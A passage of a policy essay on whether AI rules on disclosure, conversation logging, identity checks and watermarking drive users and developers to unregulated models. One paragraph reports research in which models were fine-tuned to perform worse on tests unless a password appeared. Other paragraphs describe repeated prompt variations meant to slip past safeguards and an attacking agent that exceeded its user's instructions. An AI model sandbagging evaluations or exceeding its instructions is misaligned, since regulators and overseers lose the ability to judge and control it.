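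None of these accounts covers the period since the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Later cases could also be hard to spot, because companies do not have to announce that they have postponed a launch.

Many developers seem to have chosen the easier option of staying in the market and disclosing little. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes a search in early August for the training summaries that the AI Act requires. The Lab found 39 and judged that 20 models lacked one. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the official template calls for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. That omission may be lawful if the two share a base model.

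### Avoiding a duty by design

Compute thresholds are an obvious target for a developer that wants to avoid triggering a duty, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that improve a model without a matching increase in training compute.

Fine-tuning, the simplest method, means training a finished model further on specially chosen data. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that fine-tuning raises performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and its developer adds another 15% through fine-tuning. The model crosses the EU's threshold for systemic risk only if the law counts the fine-tuning, which brings the total to 1.035 × 10²⁵.

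Reusing an earlier model can reduce training compute much more. In distillation, for example, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse could cut the compute needed by up to ten times. A developer might own a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and want a successor that would take 5 × 10²⁵ from scratch. With a tenfold reduction, the successor would take 5 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold, although the two models together would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁵. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the AI Act did not make clear whether the earlier model's compute counted.

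A developer can also enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, which saves 20–76% of the compute. Or it can train a model less and use more compute on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much per answer usually makes up for a hundredfold cut in training. Avoiding publication duties this way is expensive, because the developer pays for the extra compute every time someone asks a question. Unlike the cost of a safety framework, this cost would give the developer a reason to raise prices.

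Pistillo and Villalobos present all four techniques as potential loopholes. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use them, so their use alone doesn't show that a developer is trying to avoid regulation. Quinn Emanuel cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly built its model with limited access to computing power, as a reason to question compute thresholds. If the reports are right, limited access forced DeepSeek to economise on computing power.

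Legislators have anticipated some of these moves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), California's SB 53 counts the compute used in fine-tuning and other modifications. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in October 2025 before its final amendments, also covered smaller models distilled from large ones. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a company can't get below the $500 million threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

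The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, which gives developers a reason to understate them. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish only the test results that make its model look ordinary, or train the model to do badly on purpose. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude so that a password in the prompt changed how well the models performed on a test. A commercial developer that lowered its model's scores this way would lose sales, since high scores attract customers.

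The division of work between companies seems to create a more serious gap, partly because the gap can arise without anyone trying to avoid a rule. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, discuss downstream developers, the many people and companies that modify somebody else's model. These developers can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, and they may lack the information to judge the result. Few of them have duties under the AI Act. A published safety report may therefore describe a model that refuses dangerous requests while a user runs a modified copy that answers them, and fuller disclosure by the original developer would not change that.

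Companies could also exploit this division. Yew and colleagues point out that a provider can define a system's intended purpose so narrowly that customers who use it beyond that purpose become providers and take over the duties. Customers can adapt a system with prompts instead of retraining it, and then argue that they have not substantially modified it. Microsoft made a similar argument in data protection when it claimed that schools, not Microsoft, had to inform students about their data.

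A developer might also train its models outside the EU because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. Or it might run a model abroad and have staff there pass on decisions based on the output, hoping that the output would not count as used in the EU. Google made a similar argument when sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law, saying that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

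| Way of avoiding a duty | Documented so far | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or withhold a release | 68 cases in the EU and UK, mostly because of data protection law | Doing so because of a publication duty |
| Stay under a compute threshold | Developers use the techniques for other reasons | Using them to escape a duty |
| Hide a model's capabilities | Researchers have shown that it can work | A developer doing it to avoid classification |
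| Pass duties along the supply chain | Microsoft's argument about schools, under data protection law | The same move under the AI Act |
| Rely on the location of servers or staff | Google's argument in Illinois, which failed to end the case | The same move under the AI Act |

The idea that developers will avoid the AI Act's publication duties therefore remains mostly a prediction. A frontier developer would also probably save little by avoiding them, perhaps under a million dollars a year by the estimates above, so developers have a stronger motive to avoid duties that require costly testing and security than duties that only require publication.

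### Competition between jurisdictions

Differences between countries give companies another kind of leverage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. Meanwhile, governments compete for investment, and companies use that competition to shape or escape the rules.

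In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that rescinded several safety and transparency measures. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that the order may invite companies to move operations to the United States and make strict rules harder for other countries to maintain. The article also describes a trade-off for governments. If they tolerate differences between their rules, they risk arbitrage, but if each insists on its own rules, they split the market and force companies to build separate products.

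The usual reply is that companies will accept strict rules to keep access to a large market. If making separate versions of a product is expensive, a company may apply the strictest rule everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Apple did this when the EU required USB-C chargers. Lancieri and colleagues doubt the same will happen with AI, because Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launches in Europe and governments increasingly treat AI as a national security issue.

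Lancieri and colleagues' doubts apply less to publication duties, because a company can publish one safety framework and use most of it in California, New York and the EU without changing its model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a rough consensus on frontier AI rules, despite disagreements over definitions and scope. The more alike the rules are, the less a developer gains by moving. Google's and Meta's withdrawals from China, the clearest that Lancieri and colleagues cite, were responses to censorship, which is a far heavier demand than publishing a document.

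However, access to the European market has not been enough to make every developer comply. The AI Accountability Lab found a training summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models. This fits what Lancieri and colleagues call partial evasion, in which some companies comply, others do not, and the products of both remain available. A developer that gives its weights away probably has less to lose from a European ban, since it earns nothing directly from downloads and people can keep sharing the files.

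These companies did not move to China to avoid the Act's requirements, so their silence is not evidence that the Act has driven developers abroad. But a user who leaves a compliant developer can turn to capable models from companies that have ignored at least one of the Act's duties.

### What open, closed and offshore developers disclose

When a user switches from one developer's model to another's, how much information the public loses depends on how much each developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100, with one point for each type of information they disclose adequately. Thirty-four points cover the data and computing power used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had made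 several of the tests harder.

The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight closed ones because of IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30. The published group averages imply an average of about 40 for the four large closed developers, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney, two closed American developers. Someone who moves from one of the four large closed developers to DeepSeek or Alibaba therefore typically chooses a developer that discloses somewhat less, although a move from xAI to DeepSeek has the opposite effect.

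Some of the difference reflects companies' willingness to participate. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, as they did for Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

The French developer Mistral was in the lowest group with xAI and Midjourney, so being based in Europe does not guarantee openness. Signatories of the EU's code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. All these scores predate California's law and the Commission's power to impose fines.

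The total scores also combine different kinds of information, some much more useful than others for investigating misuse. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture, which are easy to find out once a model can be downloaded. An investigator would learn more from reports of misuse or figures on how often a company enforces its usage policy. The nine American companies outscored the four others mainly on use and its effects, the part of the index that includes this information. Open-weight developers can disclose information about misuse and enforcement only for their own hosted services.

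## Conversation records and identity checks

A developer can report misuse of its model only if it has some record of how people use it. Most of these records exist because of company policy rather than law. When other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps logs of those requests for up to 30 days by default, and the logs can include prompts and answers. Approved business customers can choose zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing each request.

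In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models. Customers objected, and within three months the company announced a way for them to keep the records themselves. This episode is the closest thing to a test of whether record-keeping drives users away. But it involved one company's policy, not a law, and the customers known to have held off using the models were lawful businesses.

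### Why providers want records

Checking each request with an automated filter and then discarding it fails when every request looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a person who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 succeeds. A reviewer who saw the variations together would immediately recognise the attempt, but a filter that judges them one at a time cannot compare them.

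Warning signs can also be spread across separate conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described such a case to reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A computer security student might ask either question, but the two together could point to a planned attack.

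Larger operations involve AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Records can also expose an agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by breaking into a database its user never asked it to touch.

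These examples make it plausible that conversation records catch some attacks that single-request checks miss. But Anthropic and OpenAI published no count of such attacks when they announced their monitoring plans, so the share of harm that monitoring prevents (*m* in the earlier model) remains unknown.

### Why customers object

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that conversations with AI deserve similar legal protection to conversations with a doctor or lawyer because people tell AI increasingly personal things.

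Businesses often have confidentiality duties to other people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports among the records that only certain people may see. A business whose data is stored at a new company may also have to notify all its customers and update its contracts, even if nobody ever reads the data.

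Stored conversations can also reach people who were never meant to have them. Under its June policy, Anthropic deletes records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, so a court order could extend the period. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years and share logs with the authorities during an investigation. A thief who breaks into the provider's storage could take whatever is there. Zero data retention reduces all these risks because little is stored.

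The fraudster in the earlier example could weigh the risk of a log against the value of a better model, but a law firm can't make that trade if the log would breach its duty to its clients. For the firm, a record-keeping requirement then has the same effect as an access restriction. This weakens the distinction between the two kinds of rule, though more for honest users with confidential information than for the risky users the displacement claim concerns.

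### The 30-day rule

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic required traffic for both to be retained for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule covered all traffic, including traffic through other companies' clouds, and overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

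The rule changed nothing for Anthropic's consumer plans, where the company already kept conversations. Businesses with zero retention had to switch on storage for the part of their account that would use the new models, and could leave it off elsewhere. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in controlled cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

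In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that, the day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, although Microsoft resells the model through its own cloud. Mentat is a minor website, so the claim needs confirmation from a stronger source. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes banks, healthcare providers and law firms that could not adopt the models under the data retention rule. Anthropic acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models with data retention. It consulted more than 100 customers about an alternative, but did not say how many of them had refused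 the models or what they used instead.

Those businesses had several options, and most of them did not involve an unregulated model.

| Option in summer 2026 | What the business gives up | Who can look for patterns across requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accept retention for some work only | Some confidentiality in that work | Anthropic |
| Keep an older Claude model with zero retention | The new model's abilities | No provider |
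| Move to a rival's closed model with zero retention | The cost of switching | No provider, until the rival adds a new system |
| Run an open-weight model on its own machines | Some quality, and the cost of running it | Only the business itself |
| Do without AI for sensitive work | The benefit of AI there | Nobody needs to |

An older Claude model was the easiest choice, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets customers who qualify for zero retention keep using earlier models under their existing agreements. A business that did this stayed with a compliant developer. Of the options in the table, only switching to an open-weight model counts as displacement to an unregulated system, and a bank with its own computing staff could do that more easily than most businesses.

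Some firms seem to have not used AI for some of their work. One customer Anthropic quotes said the new safeguards would let it use AI in regulated and highly sensitive areas where it previously could not. This is a testimonial in a product announcement, but it is consistent with a leakage rate below 1.

Employees may not follow their employer's choice of AI tools. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes staff who move customer data into unapproved AI tools when the approved ones are inconvenient. If a company bans Fable 5 to avoid creating a record and an employee opens a personal Claude account instead, the data end up in a consumer service that also keeps conversations, in a record the company doesn't control.

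The episode is also a poor test of retention alone, because customers who stayed away in June may have done so over price or safeguards instead. Fable 5 was expensive, and it could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, which Anthropic says happened in under 5% of sessions. CX Today reports that when Anthropic changed course, it said it was responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards".

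Customers could escape Anthropic's rule by moving to a closed rival, but a law that bound every large developer would remove that option and make open-weight models more attractive. The episode may therefore overstate how many customers any one developer would lose under a law, and understate the share of those customers who would switch to open weights. Few of the customers who switched would be dangerous, so the loss of monitoring would matter mainly if an intruder or a dishonest employee misused a lawful firm's system.

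### OpenAI's system for monitoring without retention

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff see the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the principle, and *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, adds details from OpenAI's setup guide.

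When an automated filter refers an interaction for further checks or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

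Software then examines related records together. If it finds a likely threat, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can show OpenAI the content.

Because the system stores only flagged and sampled interactions, it may hold less evidence than a complete 30-day log. Suppose an attack consists of ten harmless-looking requests, none of which triggers the filter, and the system samples 5% of requests at random, a rate chosen only for illustration. The chance that it stores at least two of the ten is about 9%. How much evidence the system keeps therefore depends heavily on the sampling policy, and OpenAI could sample suspicious accounts at a higher rate.

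OpenAI also offers a version in which it stores the encrypted records itself and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers. It may also keep content that its filters flag, and let staff read it, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the affected customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but also warns any customer who is misusing the service.

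### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded a day after OpenAI's preview by saying that customers would be able to keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud, according to *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic had already discussed alternatives with its customers, so OpenAI probably hastened the announcement more than it caused the change. On 1 September Anthropic presented the design as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

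Under this design, prompts and answers go to the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it and decides what to do.

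Who runs the monitoring depends on where the customer bought access. For Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs it and the data stay in that provider's environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The Stack points out that customers still have to accept monitoring, and that only control over the stored data has moved.

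The designs differ in who learns of a threat. OpenAI receives a limited signal and can act on it, whereas Anthropic describes alerts that go directly to the customer and don't require review by Anthropic employees. This works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief uses an employee's password. But if the customer's own managers are planning a fraud, the alert goes to them and could warn them. Checks on single requests still apply and might catch the fraud. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what it would learn in such a case.

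It also doesn't explain whether the software can compare different customers' records. Anthropic justified keeping records partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. If each organisation's records stay separate, an attacker using credentials stolen from several organisations might appear only as a small anomaly in each.

### Rollout and open questions

OpenAI began to roll out Private Safety Processing to customers on 22 September, according to Convective. It had promised a technical white paper that month, and its developer documentation now cites an appendix of that paper. Anthropic's safeguards reached public beta in late November. They work on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but support for Microsoft's was still to come.

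As of late November, Anthropic still applied the 30-day retention rule by default to its newest models, including Fable 5.2, so headlines announcing that it had dropped the rule were exaggerated. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new safeguards, but Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, for example after misuse.

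Customers mostly have to trust that the monitoring works as described. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that the companies had not disclosed how their software reads content that they say they cannot see. Presumably this is possible partly because the customer's key system lets automated programs, but not people, decrypt records. If so, customers would need a way to check which program was requesting decryption.

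The technology for such checks exists. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, proposes confidential computing, which runs a program in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Remote attestation adds cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider must change its detection software as attacks change, and each change replaces the program that customers had agreed to trust.

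Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes a similar point about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers the design entirely feasible but hard to verify, and says it moves the burden of investigation to customers without removing it. Legal exposure probably moves to customers too. A court could order a bank to produce its AI conversations, and data thieves would have a new target.

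### Identity checks

Both systems give businesses more privacy if they identify themselves to the provider. OpenAI grants zero retention only to customers it has approved, and it makes them responsible for their users' conduct. Individuals cannot get the same terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT. A criminal who wants no record therefore gains little from these offers unless they pose as a legitimate business or take over a legitimate business's account.

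Some of the misuse that Anthropic reports involved accounts taken over with stolen business credentials, so a check at registration would have identified the victim, not the attacker. Resellers create the same problem when they pass an identity check once and then sell access to strangers. An identity check helps investigators much more when they also have records showing unusual changes in how an account is used.

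For individuals, the most visible identity checks concern age. OpenAI has begun estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. According to Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*, OpenAI gives people the under-18 version if it is unsure of their age and offers adults ways to verify theirs. Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for ID in some cases or countries, and called this a worthwhile compromise of adults' privacy.

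This arrangement softens the incentive to leave, since an adult who refuses the check keeps the restricted under-18 version of ChatGPT. The burden is then whichever is smaller, what they lose by showing identification or what they lose by using the restricted version. Suppose someone values their anonymity at €40 a month and the unrestricted features at €10. They will decline the check, and will leave only if the full version's advantage over the best alternative was worth less than €10 a month to them. Someone who came for the material that the restricted version blocks may lose almost all of the service's value. They have much the same reason to leave as a visitor who meets an identity check on an adult website.

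Identity checks can also give users access to restricted models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to partners it has approved, so a security firm that accepts vetting can get a model that anonymous users can't. This gives the firm more reason to stay with the regulated developer instead of moving to an unregulated model.

### Reports to the authorities

Zero data retention has an exception for child sexual abuse material. US law requires providers to report apparent cases, and OpenAI keeps flagged images from zero-retention customers for human review. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the November release of a new detection tool, along with support for police investigators.

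An offender has an obvious reason to avoid a service that might report them, and a model on their own computer sends no images to a provider. But the large services also refuse to produce such material, so an offender's move to an open-weight model doesn't by itself show whether they left because of the refusal, the risk of a report, or both.

Threats of violence raise a different problem because the person may only want to talk. Altman wrote that OpenAI's systems could refer conversations to human reviewers if they involved threats to someone's life or plans to harm others. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Such a policy could save lives, but it could also discourage people who fear a visit from the police from speaking openly. If they tell no one, or turn to a model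 that reports nobody, the company loses the chance to intervene. Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on how often reports lead to useful help and how many people the policy deters.

### Saying less instead of leaving

People who dislike having their conversations recorded can keep their account but stop mentioning certain subjects. The simple model of displacement assumes that each person either stays or leaves, so it doesn't account for these users. Someone might ask a commercial chatbot about travel and recipes but use a model running on a laptop for medical or legal questions. The provider would see an active account and no sign that some questions had gone elsewhere.

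Anthropic's June rule made this kind of division easy for businesses, since they could switch on retention for one workspace and keep confidential work in another. Their total use of Claude might hardly have changed even if they kept their most sensitive work away from the newest model. Subscription numbers are therefore a poor measure of how people respond to logging. A better study would compare the subjects people raise before and after they learn that their conversations are recorded, but researchers would need access to the conversations users want to protect.

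The effect on harm depends on which users withhold questions. When a patient avoids a health question, society loses some useful advice without becoming safer. When a fraudster asks the regulated model only for the innocent parts of a plan, the provider's records omit the most revealing evidence, so *m* falls even though nobody has closed an account. The fraudster must then get the rest from a source that may be worse, or do it without help.

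Knowing that records exist probably affects users' behavior more than whether the law requires them. A law requiring 30 days of storage might change little on consumer plans, but publicity about it could make some users more careful by alerting them to records that already existed.

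## Labels, watermarks and explanations

Unlike a log, which stays with the company, a watermark travels with the text or picture. It matters most to people who want to pass off AI output as human work or as a real photograph. In the earlier model, its burden *t* may be large for a cheating student or a forger, but it is close to zero for most other users, even someone who wants help planning a crime and never shows the answer to anyone.

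### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a random number to choose among several candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Watermarking replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the words are consistent with it.

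Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key selects a different half of the candidate words to favour at each step. Watermarked text uses a favoured word 60% of the time, and other text does so 50% of the time. In a passage with 25 free choices, the watermarked text contains 15 favoured words on average instead of 12.5, a difference that often arises by chance. With 400 free choices, it contains 240 on average instead of 200, and a difference that large almost never arises by chance.

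The model also has to be free to choose between different words. Only one answer correctly completes "2 + 2 =", so that answer can't be watermarked. For the same reason, Anthropic expects computer code to carry less of the watermark than ordinary prose, and a proofread essay may carry too little to detect.

OpenAI published test results for its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Because detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, a person who edits AI text heavily may hide its origin without changing models.

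A text watermark also reveals much less than a log. Anthropic's contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. An investigator who finds it in a scam email learns that Claude probably helped to write the email, but not who asked. If the scammer moves to an unmarked model, the authorities lose that clue and, more seriously, any record of the conversation that the developer would have kept.

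The victim probably could not have checked the email. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers among those eligible for its detector, which is still in private preview. Because so few people can check for the mark, a scammer has little reason to fear it.

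### Marks in open-weight models

The watermark enters the text when software uses a key to pick each word from the probabilities the model produces. The company that runs a closed model controls this step, but people who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without the key. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, conclude that watermarks designed for closed models therefore do not work for open ones. Google has released its text watermark for use with the software of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models (InfoQ, 2026). Operators can choose to use it, but the model's developer cannot make them switch it on.

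Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the model's parameters, so that the output carries it whatever software runs the model. The watermark then has to survive changes to those parameters. People often train a downloaded model further, merge it with another, or quantize it, which means storing the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the existing methods were not robust to such changes, which many people make for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

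Researchers are testing newer methods. *OpenStamp* (2026) measures how well marks survive quantization and further training. It notes that after a model is trained on instructions, a mark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, which are most of what people want from a chatbot. A developer can release an open-weight model with a watermark but cannot guarantee that the mark will survive in the copy somebody uses.

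The law does not require all AI-generated content to be marked. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) interprets the AI Act's marking duty as applying to whoever provides a finished system, such as an app, but not to the developer of the underlying model or to a private user who runs that model. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* accordingly expects watermarks to be useful mainly for content from popular models, and of limited use where the stakes are high.

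### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one of them an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for hidden marks, and found them in 19 systems (38%). Adding up their results by type of system shows that the use of hidden marks depends heavily on who controls the model.

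| How the image generator was built | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| The company's own model in its own service | 8 of 10 |
| Another developer's model, reached over the internet | 6 of 15 |
| Open models run on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Somebody else's model under the service's own brand | 3 of 15 |

Stability AI marked the pictures from its own DreamStudio service, but the researchers found no mark when they used three versions of its Stable Diffusion model through the standard pages on Hugging Face. Most of the popular apps supplied unmarked pictures in 2025, so someone who wanted one did not have to install anything or find an illegal service.

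The marks that did exist were often weak. Twelve systems relied at least partly on metadata, a note in the file that social media platforms often strip out automatically. Only nine systems added a visible label, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying. That left four systems (8%) with a visible label that users could not remove.

These figures describe voluntary practice, because Rijsbosch and colleagues did their work before the duty applied. The researchers may also have missed secret watermarks that companies had not documented. Enforcement will be difficult because only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face listed a provider in an EU country.

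Large developers have done more since then. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company added Google's invisible SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. OpenAI had put signed metadata in its images since 2024, but a screenshot or an upload can destroy metadata, and the watermark is meant to survive both. In August, Google made its visible labels optional on several models, according to a Forbes report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* (2026). That need not conflict with the AI Act, which requires providers to use machine-readable marks.

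Evidence on marking AI-generated text so far comes from individual companies. At least 14 of the 18 models on Anthropic's list now watermark their text. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code on marking AI content, but signing does not show that they mark their content or that the marks work.

### What users said in 2023 and did in 2026

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before it used one, and it surveyed ChatGPT users about the idea. The Wall Street Journal obtained the results, which the software developer Willison (2024) quotes. In April 2023, nearly 30% of those surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, and 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. But in another survey that month, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

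The 30% who said they would use the chatbot less were responding to a case in which OpenAI introduced watermarking and a rival did not. TechSpot, for example, overstated the result by leaving out the rival. When one company acts alone, unhappy users can get an unmarked service of similar quality from another company. As with Anthropic's retention rule, a law that bound every large developer would close off that route, and the survey did not cover what users would do then.

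The survey answers have other limits. People who said they would use ChatGPT less might have meant one fewer task a month. They may also have exaggerated, since saying this in a survey is easier than changing tools. Or the figure may be too low, because a student who uses ChatGPT to cheat might not want to tell OpenAI that a watermark would be a problem. The survey also didn't distinguish people who wanted to pass off forgeries from those who disliked watermarks for legitimate reasons, such as novelists.

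Willison concluded from the Journal's report that a watermark was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage as long as rivals had none. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gave different reasons for waiting: translation or rewording by another model could defeat the method, and it might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. The expectation of losing users may still have delayed the watermark more than any actual loss could have.

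Something close to the survey's scenario happened in August 2026, when Anthropic began to watermark text from its new models. It did this worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. OpenAI did not announce a text watermark until October, so for about two months a Claude user who objected could switch to ChatGPT.

Some users did leave. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted on X about cancelling. Business Insider spoke to four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations.

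The company has an interest in saying so, and it said so within a week of the announcement. Cancellation figures also exclude people who used Claude less without cancelling, so they do not disprove the 30%. But they suggest that few people disliked the mark enough to cancel immediately, even with unmarked rivals available.

The people who left mostly had ordinary reasons. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic who feared that marked code could trigger penalty clauses in client contracts and began to look at Chinese providers. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried that even a light edit by Claude could leave a mark and was moving to the coding tool Cursor and xAI's Grok. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude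 Users Loudly Revolt*, some users admitted that they did not want clients or teachers who expected human work to discover that it was done by AI.

Only Rajtmajer's search for Chinese providers comes close to displacement toward unregulated systems, and Rajtmajer was still exploring. Grok comes from a large American company that must apply the same marks in Europe. Under its October decision, OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and marks text for business customers who connect their own software to its models only if they ask. An American student who wants unmarked text therefore still has a lawful source in ChatGPT. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that dedicated cheats will turn to open-weight models or to companies outside the EU's reach, but for now most of them don't need to.

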